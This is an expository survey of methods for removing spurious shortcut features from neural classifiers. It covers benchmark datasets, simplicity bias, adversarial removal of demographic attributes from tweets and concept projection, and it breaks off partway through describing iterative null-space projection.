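# Methods for removing spurious shortcut features from neural classifiers

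## Shortcut features, and how their removal is measured

A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, is a property of the input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but is not the property its designers want it to use. The property they want it to use is called the intended feature. Suppose someone trains a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in most of the training photographs the waterbirds are on lakes and the landbirds are in forests. The network can label nearly all of these photographs from the background alone, but a network that does this will mislabel a duck in a forest.

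*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In one of its examples, a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

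Text classifiers can learn shortcuts too. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp restaurant and business reviews more often as the rating rose, from never in one-star reviews to always in five-star reviews. They then trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict the rating. Its accuracy was 63.4% on test reviews with the same link between word and rating, and 36.4% when they reversed the link. Writing style can also be a shortcut. In another test, a second language model rewrote the reviews in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, with the choice of author linked to the rating. Reversing that link lowered BERT's accuracy from 60.4% to 33.3%.

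### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A neural classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, its representation, and the head, a small classifier often consisting of a single layer, turns that vector into a label. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both parts to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible:

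$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the prediction, $y_i$ the correct label and $\ell$ a penalty for the difference between them. The labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ are the source data. The classifier has to work on the target data, whose distribution may differ.

Suppose the source data contains 1,000 bird photographs: 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background gets 950 right (95%). Each combination of label and shortcut value forms a group, so there are four groups, and the classifier scores 100% in two of them and 0% in the other two. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is 0%. On target data with 250 photographs in each group, it gets 500 right (50%).

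A second classifier, which uses the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group, would score 90% on all three measures. Its average accuracy on the source data is lower than the first classifier's. Standard training compares classifiers by this average, and mismatched photographs make up only a twentieth of it.

The target score depends on how often bird and background disagree. The mix rate $r$ is the share of target examples on which the intended feature and the shortcut point to different labels. A classifier that reads the shortcut without error scores $1-r$, so at a mix rate of 5% the background classifier scores 95% without using the bird. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the mix rate, which is one reason most studies report it.

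### Why the simpler feature tends to win

Networks often rely on the shortcut even when the intended feature would predict the label at least as well. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple decision rules before complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy from it.

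In one experiment, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. Zeros were always paired with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digit. Replacing the photograph with a random one did not change their outputs, while replacing the digit destroyed their performance. The networks ignored the photographs even though a network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

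The digit was also slightly the better predictor, which could explain that result. A second experiment rules out this explanation. The simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. Small networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the simple feature was deleted, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples, so neither their size nor a shortage of data had limited their accuracy. These data were synthetic, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the finding extends to ordinary datasets. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a milder effect in experiments where the simple features were predictive only for some subgroups, and the complex features kept part of their influence.

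Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attribute simplicity bias to the order in which a network learns features. The network learns simple features quickly and computes them in its early layers, where they keep the later layers from learning more complex ones.

A newer account explains when a network will leave the shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two costs: the bits needed to write down the decision rule, $L$, and the extra bits $D$ needed per example to correct what the rule gets wrong. For $N$ examples the total is $L + N D$. A simple rule has a low $L$, and an accurate rule has a low $D$. The intended rule therefore becomes the cheaper one once

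$$N > \frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{intended}}}$$

In the bird example, if the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, correcting a background rule takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, while a perfect bird rule needs no correction. If the bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down, it needs fewer bits in total only after about 3,500 photographs, more than three times the number in the example. With 99% agreement, this takes about 12,400 photographs. With 100% agreement, the formula's denominator is zero, and the bird rule needs more bits in total no matter how many such photographs are added.

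In practice, Marty and colleagues measure how simple a rule is by how little data a network needs to learn it. They tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits, where shape was the intended feature and colour was a shortcut. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks changed gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch. More data did not always help. When the images also carried small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did but took long to learn, training on large datasets shifted the networks from the digit towards the watermarks.

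### What the labels leave open

When the shortcut and the label agree on every source example, the correlation is complete and the denominator is zero. Without the 50 mismatched photographs, both rules, bird and background, score 100% on the other 950. Held-out photographs from the same source cannot distinguish the two rules either. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes this using the set of all classifiers whose expected loss on the source distribution is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Under complete correlation, that set contains shortcut classifiers even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

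D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general condition underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out source data. Which one it returns then depends on something other than the data, such as simplicity bias, the network's design or chance. They found that networks differing only in the random seed used in training could perform alike on ordinary tests but quite differently on tests aimed at particular weaknesses.

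A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that a network's architecture affects which shortcuts it can learn. Their training images had stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two corners, so shape, location or the number of white pixels could be used to tell them apart. A fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. A convolutional network could not have learned that shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

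Underspecification differs from the case where the best possible source classifier must use the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of skin photographs on which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the ink carries information about the label, and a classifier that ignores it loses source accuracy. With complete correlation, a classifier can ignore the shortcut without losing source accuracy, provided the intended feature is as easy to read from the input.

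Under incomplete correlation, some source examples break the pattern. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) observes that most earlier work assumed this case and gave such examples extra weight. The 50 mismatched photographs are evidence against the background rule, but a large network can classify them correctly without learning about birds, by using the background for the other 950 and memorising the 50. Results on the standard test sets are consistent with this.

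### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Most methods for incomplete correlation use the same three test sets, though some researchers doubt that these measure the right thing. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first test set and defined the groups for all three in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The last two columns of the table give the paper's results for standard training.

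| Test set | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

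Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another, with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background in the training data. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often wrote contradictions by adding "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so those words predict the label "contradictory".

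In all three cases, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in even their worst group. The failure appeared only on new examples, as one would expect if the networks had memorised the rare cases.

In the Waterbirds test set, half of each kind of bird is on water and half on land, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting the groups back to their shares in the training data, so the 97.3% describes performance on data like the training data and is a poor guide to performance on data with balanced groups.

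The baseline also depends heavily on the length of training and the strength of the penalty on large weights. The 60.0% comes from training to convergence. Standard training reached only 21.3% in the worst group with a strong penalty, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while the average stayed above 93% in both cases. Daniels and colleagues got 51.1% with their set-up. An improvement over standard training therefore means little unless we know which version of standard training was used.

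To create complete correlation, Lee and colleagues made dataset variants marked "-CC" by deleting the mismatched groups from the source data and leaving the target data unchanged. In Waterbirds-CC, every source waterbird is on water and every source landbird is on land. Standard training then reached 7.0% accuracy in the worst group, close to the 0% of a classifier that uses only the background.

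Two different datasets are called CelebA-CC. Lee and colleagues built theirs from attribute pairs other than hair colour and gender, for instance an open mouth as the label and lipstick as the shortcut. Daniels and colleagues kept hair colour and gender, so their source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

MultiNLI-CC keeps only contradictions that contain a negation word and "entailed" or "neutral" examples that do not. The presence or absence of a negation word cannot determine three labels, so Daniels and colleagues merge "entailed" and "neutral" into one label to make the correlation complete. On the three-label version, standard training scored 22.8% in the worst group, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

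### The extra information a method can use

If the source labels cannot separate two rules, something else must. Methods for removing shortcuts differ most in what they ask for.

Attribute labels give the value of the shortcut for each example, such as the background of a photograph or the age of a tweet's author. Group labels give the combination of shortcut and task label. If the source data already have task labels, either kind can be derived from the other. Attribute labels can also come from a separate collection without task labels, which matters a great deal when the shortcut and task label are completely correlated in the source data. In that case, background labels for the 950 matched photographs add no information to the bird labels, and the groups a method would strengthen are empty. Background labels do add information if they come from other photographs, in which birds and scenery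 vary independently.

Unlabelled target data can show where the candidate rules disagree. Lee and colleagues give the example of training images that show cows on grass and camels on sand. An animal classifier and a background classifier would disagree about a picture of a cow in the desert. This disagreement can be detected without a label, and a single label for that picture then shows which classifier is right. A few target labels can therefore help a lot if they are for examples on which the rules disagree.

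Human judgement can replace labels. A person may know in advance that scenery should not matter, look at a map of the image regions that influenced a prediction, or describe the task in words. Each of these requires the person to recognise the shortcut, which is easier with a lake than with a subtle pattern in writing style.

Some methods also use information about the shortcut that their descriptions leave out. Researchers choose settings such as training length by checking accuracy on a validation set. If that set has group labels or balanced groups, the choice relies on knowledge of the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set to compare methods under stable conditions, and they warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

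### Encoded in the representation, or used in the decision

Removing a shortcut can mean either erasing the attribute from the representation or only stopping the classifier from basing its decision on that attribute.

An encoder could output two numbers, one for the bird ($+1$ for a waterbird, $-1$ for a landbird) and one for the background ($+1$ for water, $-1$ for land). A head with weights $(1, 0)$ classifies images by the bird, and a head with weights $(0, 1)$ classifies them by the background. Both classifiers have the same representation, which encodes the background perfectly, but only the second uses the background to classify.

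Researchers test whether a representation encodes an attribute by training a probe, a separate classifier that tries to predict the attribute from fixed representations. To test whether the original classifier uses the attribute in its decisions, they change the attribute and observe the output. Shah and colleagues used images that each combined a digit and a photograph, and replaced one of the two parts with the same part of another, randomly chosen image. Marty and colleagues shuffled one feature across the test set and measured the drop in accuracy.

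The two tests can disagree. The photographs did not affect the decisions of Shah and colleagues' networks, but the encoders may still have retained information about them. Other networks evidently retain features they do not use. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* cites work in which networks that relied on a shortcut had also captured the intended features, which were recovered by retraining only the final layer on target data. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), networks learn shortcuts early in training, and traces of them remain in the representation even after the network has learned features that generalise.

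Probe accuracy is also hard to interpret when the attribute and the label are correlated. If an encoder keeps the bird and discards the background, a probe can still predict the background correctly for 95% of the 1,000 source photographs by predicting each bird's usual surroundings. On a target with equal groups, the same probe scores 50%, which is chance. Leakage is the margin by which a probe beats chance on an attribute that a method was supposed to remove. It reliably measures how much of the attribute the encoder retains only on data in which the attribute and the label vary independently.

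## Adversarial training to remove age, gender and race from tweets

One way to stop a classifier from using an attribute is to train its encoder to remove the attribute from the representation, so that the classification head has no access to it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on tweets, where the unwanted attribute was the author's age, gender or race. Their experiment is the starting point for much of the later work on text. They found that standard adversarial training removed only part of the information, although measurements taken during training suggested that it had removed all of it.

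They were concerned about systems that use text to help decide on credit, insurance or job applications. Such decisions can still depend on an applicant's age when age is left out of the inputs, because the text contains clues to it. For example, younger applicants might more often write "lol", mention homework and leave out full stops. None of these habits alone reveals a writer's age, but a network can combine hundreds of weak clues into a reasonably accurate estimate. Deleting every word that hints at age would require a very long list, and some of those words may be necessary for the task.

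### How gradient reversal works

Adversarial training adds a second small classifier, the adversary, beside the head. Both read the representation $\phi(x)$. The head $c$ predicts the task label $y$, and the adversary $a$ predicts the attribute $z$, for instance the author's age group. Training pursues two objectives together:

$$\min_{a}\ \ell(a(\phi(x)),z)$$

$$\min_{\phi,\,c}\ \ell(c(\phi(x)),y)-\lambda\,\ell(a(\phi(x)),z)$$

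The adversary learns to predict age. The encoder and the head learn the task, but the adversary's loss is subtracted from the task loss, so the encoder also learns to make age hard for the adversary to predict. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of hiding age relative to doing the task. The adversary learns from labelled examples, so the method needs attribute labels as well as task labels.

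A gradient-reversal layer combines the two objectives in one training run. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They had labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic ones, and wanted a classifier that also worked on unlabelled images of another kind. So they trained the adversary to predict which kind each image was.

The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. With tweets and age groups, one update goes as follows:

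1. The encoder turns a batch of tweets into vectors. The reversal layer passes these on unchanged, the head predicts the task label and the adversary predicts the age group.
2. The adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers its loss, so it becomes slightly better at reading age from the current vectors.
3. The head's weights move in the direction that lowers the task loss.
4. The encoder receives a gradient from each loss, which tells it how that loss would change if each of its weights rose slightly. The reversal layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The encoder's weights therefore move to lower the task loss and to raise the adversary's loss.

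With a step size $\mu$, the encoder's update is

$$\theta_\phi \leftarrow \theta_\phi-\mu\left(\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial\theta_\phi}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell_z}{\partial\theta_\phi}\right)$$

where $\ell_y$ is the task loss and $\ell_z$ the adversary's loss. Suppose that raising one encoder weight would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$ the weight still rises, but by $0.1\mu$ where it would have risen by $0.3\mu$ without an adversary. With $\lambda = 2$ it falls by $0.1\mu$, and the encoder gives up some task accuracy to hide age.

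If training goes well, the adversary's accuracy ends up near chance, which is 50% for two equally common age groups. The representation may still encode age even then.

### The experiment on PAN16

For age and gender, Elazar and Goldberg used PAN16, a collection of up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators had worked out each user's age from a published birth date or the year they began a degree. The two age groups were 18 to 34 and 35 and over. The task was mention detection, in which the researchers deleted all @-names from the tweets and the classifier had to predict whether a tweet had originally contained one.

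The training data contained 160,000 tweets and the development data 10,000. Both were divided equally among the four combinations of author age (younger or older) and mentions (present or absent). Age therefore did not predict mentions and was not a shortcut, and any probe accuracy above 50% for age counts as leakage.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and updates a running summary, here a vector of 300 numbers. The head and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units. After training, the researchers tested for leakage with a new probe, called the attacker, which had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets.

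For race, they used DIAL, a collection of tweets with estimated labels for African-American and white authors. An earlier project had inferred these labels from the author's location and the words of the tweet, so the language in DIAL predicts the race label unusually well. They used DIAL for mention detection and for a sentiment task, in which the classifier predicted whether the emojis deleted from a tweet were positive or negative.

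| Task | Attribute | Attribute predicted directly | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |

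A network trained to predict age directly from the tweets was right 64.8% of the time. When an encoder was trained only to detect mentions, a task for which age was no help, an attacker could still predict age from its output with 59.4% accuracy. Adding an adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy to 57.3%, which removed only 2.1 of the 9.4 points of leakage above chance (50%), and task accuracy fell by 2.2 points. The adversary's own accuracy was within half a point of 50%, so it did not detect the leakage that remained.

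Gender leakage fell even less, from 10.1 to 8.5 points. Race leakage fell much more, from 14.5 to 6.0 points on the sentiment task and from 21.5 to 13.1 on mention detection. The latter is still the most remaining leakage in the table.

Ready-made encoders can leak more demographic information. Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, which other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Attacker classifiers using its encodings predicted age with 67.1% accuracy and race with 84.7%, slightly better than networks trained directly to predict those attributes.

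### Why a fresh attacker does better than the adversary

The attacker scored higher than the adversary even though both had the same architecture and data. Overfitting could explain this if the encoder had learned to remove the attribute from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. These attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not removed the attribute from its training tweets either.

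A more likely explanation is that the adversary trains on vectors that keep changing, and the encoder only has to make the current adversary fail. A fresh attacker trains to the end on fixed vectors. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) saw this happen in a related experiment in *Topics to Avoid*, where they alternated between training an encoder and training an adversary to predict a text's topics. After each of the encoder's turns, the adversary could no longer tell topics apart, but it recovered them accurately once it resumed training, because the encoder had kept the topic information and encoded it differently.

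Elazar and Goldberg also tested which part of the encoder leaked. An LSTM encoder consists of a table of word vectors and a recurrent network that combines them. They swapped these parts between an unprotected encoder, trained without an adversary, and a protected one, trained with five. The attacker's accuracy for race was 67.8% with the unprotected recurrent network and protected word vectors, and 59.3% with the reverse combination. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words.

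The word vectors also contributed to the leakage, and the researchers suspected that rare words were responsible. The adversary has few chances to change the vector of a word that appears only a few times in training. To check, they repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times and collected the tweets whose race label at least nine of the ten attackers predicted correctly. Words found only in these tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words found only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Some of the consistently recognised tweets contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Rare words are only a plausible partial explanation, because the comparison is a correlation and the researchers did not retrain the encoder without those words.

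### Stronger adversaries

The researchers then tried to strengthen the adversary by adding hidden units, increasing $\lambda$, and using several adversaries with different random starting weights. The table shows some of the results for age.

| Setting | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy for age |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 74.7% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, 300 units, $\lambda = 1$ | 72.5% | 57.3% |
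| 500 units | 71.4% | 54.3% |
| 5,000 units | 73.0% | 60.2% |
| 8,000 units | 71.9% | 59.8% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.1% | 54.8% |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 69.0% | 53.2% |
| 2 adversaries | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| 5 adversaries | 70.1% | 55.7% |

The two largest adversaries left slightly more age information in the representation than having no adversary. Leakage was lowest with $\lambda = 5$, which also lowered task accuracy by 5.7 points. Leakage followed no steady trend in between, since halving $\lambda$ reduced it and doubling $\lambda$ increased it. With 10,000 development tweets, sampling error in each attacker score is only about half a point, so much of this irregularity probably comes from training.

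Settings that worked for one attribute often failed for another. For gender, the best adversary size was 8,000 units, but for race on the sentiment task, no larger adversary performed better than the original. Setting $\lambda = 5$ on that task also reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy for race to 54.8%, but the classifier learned nothing about sentiment in its first five passes through the data, and with ten adversaries it never learned the task. Combining the methods did not help.

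Orgad and Belinkov (2022) had similar trouble. They report in *BLIND* that they tried adversarial training early in their work on a different method and gave it up because it was "highly unstable and impractical".

### Whether the leakage carries over to other authors

PAN16 has only 436 authors, so an attacker might learn the habits of those particular people instead of general signs of age. To test this, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the age and gender experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. The attacker predicted the age of these new authors with 67.9% accuracy without an adversary and 53.5% with one.

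Barrett and colleagues then tested the same attackers on other collections. For age, they used blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. With the encoder trained without an adversary, the age attackers' scores fell to between 50.3% and 51.0%. With the encoder trained with one, the attackers scored about 50% on reviews and social media posts but 55.1% on blogs. For gender, Barrett and colleagues also used two new samples of tweets, on which the attackers scored between 50.7% and 52.6%. They conclude that the attackers had mostly learned patterns specific to PAN16, and that the leakage would not bias decisions about new samples.

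This partly undermines the original evidence for age and gender. The new Twitter samples had only gender labels, so the new results for age come from other kinds of writing. An attacker trained on tweets may also fail on hotel reviews because the reviews' vectors encode age differently, in a way that an attacker trained on reviews could find. Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether adversarial removal works.

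They did not test race. For race, Elazar and Goldberg had tried their attacker on 166,000 new tweets from DIAL. Its accuracy was 59.7%, higher than the 56.0% on the original development tweets.

### What happens to accuracy when the correlation changes

Elazar and Goldberg wanted to know whether the representation encoded the attribute, so they did not measure accuracy on target data with a different correlation between attribute and label. Their closest experiment used unbalanced training data where, for example, 80% of the positive tweets came from men and 80% of the negative ones from women. In the version with sentiment and race, adding an adversary lowered the classifier's accuracy on the task from 79.5% to 76.8% and the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%.

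The 2.7-point drop in task accuracy could be the desired result of the classifier no longer using race, which predicts sentiment in this data, or it could mean that the encoder discarded useful information about sentiment. Distinguishing the two would require testing on tweets where the correlation between race and sentiment is absent or reversed.

Kumar and colleagues did run such a test, on a classifier that identified an author's native language from English text. The shortcut was topic, because an author who often mentions Sweden is probably Swedish. They had no topic labels, so they computed which words were unusually common in each language group and scored every text by how many of those words it contained. Nearly all the top words were names of places, peoples and politicians. The adversary predicted these scores, and the encoder was trained to make the adversary's prediction uniform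 across the languages. To stop the encoder from merely re-encoding the topics, they trained a new adversary in every round, kept the old ones, and trained the encoder against adversaries picked at random from the whole collection.

They tested this on student essays by speakers of eleven languages, holding out the essays on one question at a time for testing. They also used Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages, training on forums about Europe and testing on unrelated ones.

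| Method | Essays, same questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, same forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Alternating training, many adversaries | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

The method scored 2.1 points higher than standard training on new essay questions but 2.8 points lower on the other Reddit forums, even though the shift there was much larger. Gradient reversal barely learned the essay task, where guessing would give about 9%. Kumar and colleagues say gradient reversal is sensitive to its settings and suits attributes with a few distinct values better than continuous scores like theirs.

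The Reddit classifier did rely less on topic. Masking the 20 most typical words for each language in the test posts lowered its accuracy on the original forums by 10.1 points, compared with 19.7 points for a classifier trained the standard way. Its accuracy on the target data did not improve, perhaps because the signs of a native language are faint in fluent writers and the adversaries removed some of them too. Members of the same laboratory, Tsvetshop, later used alternating adversarial training to reduce racial bias in hate-speech detection, according to its summary *Demoting Spurious Confounds in Text Classification*.

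### The cost of removing an attribute that predicts the label

Even a perfect adversary runs into difficulty if the attribute and the label are correlated in the source data. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, set out the reason. If the representations of two groups have the same distribution, a classifier that reads them must predict "positive" equally often in both. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the true shares of positive examples in the groups, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the classifier's error rates. Then

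$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Suppose 80% of men's tweets and 20% of women's are positive. If the adversary removes all gender information, the classifier must predict "positive" equally often for both groups, so its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 60%. With groups of equal size, it is right at most 70% of the time, however clear the sentiment of each tweet. If all men's tweets and no women's tweets are positive, the limit falls to 50%, which is chance. An adversary trained on such data removes sentiment information along with gender information. Training the adversary on separate examples, in which sentiment and gender vary independently, would avoid this conflict.

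A weaker requirement is that the representation have the same distribution for both groups among examples with the same label. This allows the groups to differ in how many positive examples they contain. Parikh and colleagues compared the two requirements on five tabular datasets and two sets of chest X-rays. They report that most well-known methods failed to remove the attribute when tested with independent probes, so for the tabular data they used Fair Normalizing Flows, which did remove it.

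On Dutch, one of the tabular datasets, a classifier with standard training had a 0.90 probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Full removal lowered this to 0.71, while removal within each label kept it at 0.89. Full removal also widened the difference in error rates between the groups from 0.05 to 0.31. But removal within each label does nothing when the label and the attribute are completely correlated, because all examples with the same label then have the same attribute value.

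### Later adversarial methods

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, tried to close the gap between adversary and attacker. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, uses BERT as the encoder and adds a small two-layer network, the scrubber, whose output goes to the head and the adversary. It trains the encoder and scrubber to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible, which for two groups means 50% each. Gradient reversal instead trains the encoder to increase the adversary's loss, which is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong. But a representation from which the adversary always predicts the wrong age group still encodes age, since reversing the predictions recovers it.

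The researchers saw the reversed-answer problem in their own experiments. They tried a second loss that penalised the adversary's probability for the correct group. With two groups, this loss led the adversary to predict the opposite one, and a probe could still recover the attribute. They used the loss only for a dataset with three groups.

They followed Elazar and Goldberg in training a fresh probe afterwards. On PAN16, the probe's accuracy fell from 60.1% to 54.7% for age and from 68.5% to 50.8% for gender, while mention detection stayed at about 89%. On DIAL, its accuracy for race fell from 81.2% to 58.2%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. Elazar and Goldberg had reduced probe accuracy to 55.7% for age and 54.8% for race, using five adversaries and a weaker LSTM encoder. Age leakage was only one point lower than in 2018, although the new classifier was much better at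 the task.

The age result also depends on the measure and the probe's position. The probe on the scrubber's output had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 50.5, almost exactly chance, although its accuracy was 4.7 points above chance. A probe on BERT's output, before the scrubber, had an F1 of 62.4, higher than the 59.0 for BERT trained without an adversary. The scrubber had filtered age out of its own output, but BERT's output still contained it.

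In another test, on PAN16 tweets labeled for both age and gender, the probe's F1 for age was 61.5 after training with an adversary for age alone, 60.6 with one for gender alone, and 53.8 with both. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that their training does not leak the attribute if, among other conditions, the adversary is always as good as possible. The attackers that succeeded in 2018 show that real adversaries can fall short of this, and a later proof (next section) shows that adversarial removal can fail.

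Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) removed the need for attribute labels in *MABR*. They attach a small detector to every layer of the encoder and train it to predict whether the classifier will get an example right, without showing it the task label. They reason that if a detector can do this from one layer's output, the example probably contains a simple cue that the classifier relies on. They mark these examples as biased, along with those the classifier gets wrong. An adversary at each layer then learns to tell marked from unmarked examples, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make them harder to tell apart.

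They tested this on predicting the sentiment of tweets, with race as the attribute, and occupations from online biographies, with gender as the attribute. For their main measure, they calculated the gap between two groups in the share of each label's examples that the classifier got right, then combined these gaps across labels. On the tweets, the gap for BERT fell from 0.243 to 0.137, and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. On the biographies, the gap fell from 0.135 to 0.101, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.7%. Without the use of several layers, the gap on the biographies fell only to 0.128.

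These numbers measure the classifier's decisions. Yin and colleagues do not report training a new attacker to predict race or gender from the representation, so we do not know how much of either attribute it still encodes. They show that their adversaries became less accurate during training, but the 2018 experiment gives good reason not to rely on an adversary's own accuracy.

In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) targeted shortcuts based on what a review is about, such as a link between food and positive ratings. They used GPT-4o to label each review with its main concept, trained a classifier to predict this concept from the review's representation, and froze the classifier. They then trained a small network, the content extractor, to make the classifier's predictions uniform. A "reversal network" (unrelated to gradient reversal) reconstructs the original representation from the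 extractor's output, and training penalises the extractor for poor reconstructions so that it doesn't discard everything. Without the reversal network, accuracy with RoBERTa on balanced Yelp reviews was 79.8%, compared with 91.5% for the full method. A final step trains another small network to bring the original and filtered representations close together, with an adjustable limit on how close.

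The concept classifier stays frozen, so the extractor can fool it more easily than Elazar and Goldberg's encoder could fool its adversary, which kept learning. A test with a newly trained attacker would therefore be especially informative, but Kocak and colleagues report none. They measured accuracy on reviews in which each concept was equally common among positive and negative ratings. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.8% with standard training to 83.5% on IMDB film reviews, and from 89.3% to 91.5% on Yelp. Two other models gained between 1.8 and 2.3 points. The training reviews covered the concepts most strongly linked to the rating, and the test reviews covered those least linked to it, so the subject matter changed along with the correlation. The gains may therefore partly reflect better performance on unfamiliar subjects.

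## Projecting a concept out of a trained representation

Another approach leaves the trained encoder unchanged and edits the vectors it produces. These methods find the directions in the representation that encode the unwanted attribute, which papers on this approach call a concept, and delete them. This requires concept labels but doesn't require training the encoder against an adversary. The methods can prevent linear probes from predicting the concept, but if the concept is correlated with the task label, as a shortcut is, they tend to delete information about the task too.

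### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). It uses linear probes, which predict the concept from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. The weights define a direction $w$, and the probe responds only to differences along that direction. If $w$ has length one, the projection

$$x' = x-(w\cdot x)\,w$$

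removes everything the probe was using. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the encoder's vectors.
2. Project every vector as above, so that this probe becomes useless.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and project again, until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Keep the encoder and the projections fixed, and retrain the head on the projected vectors.

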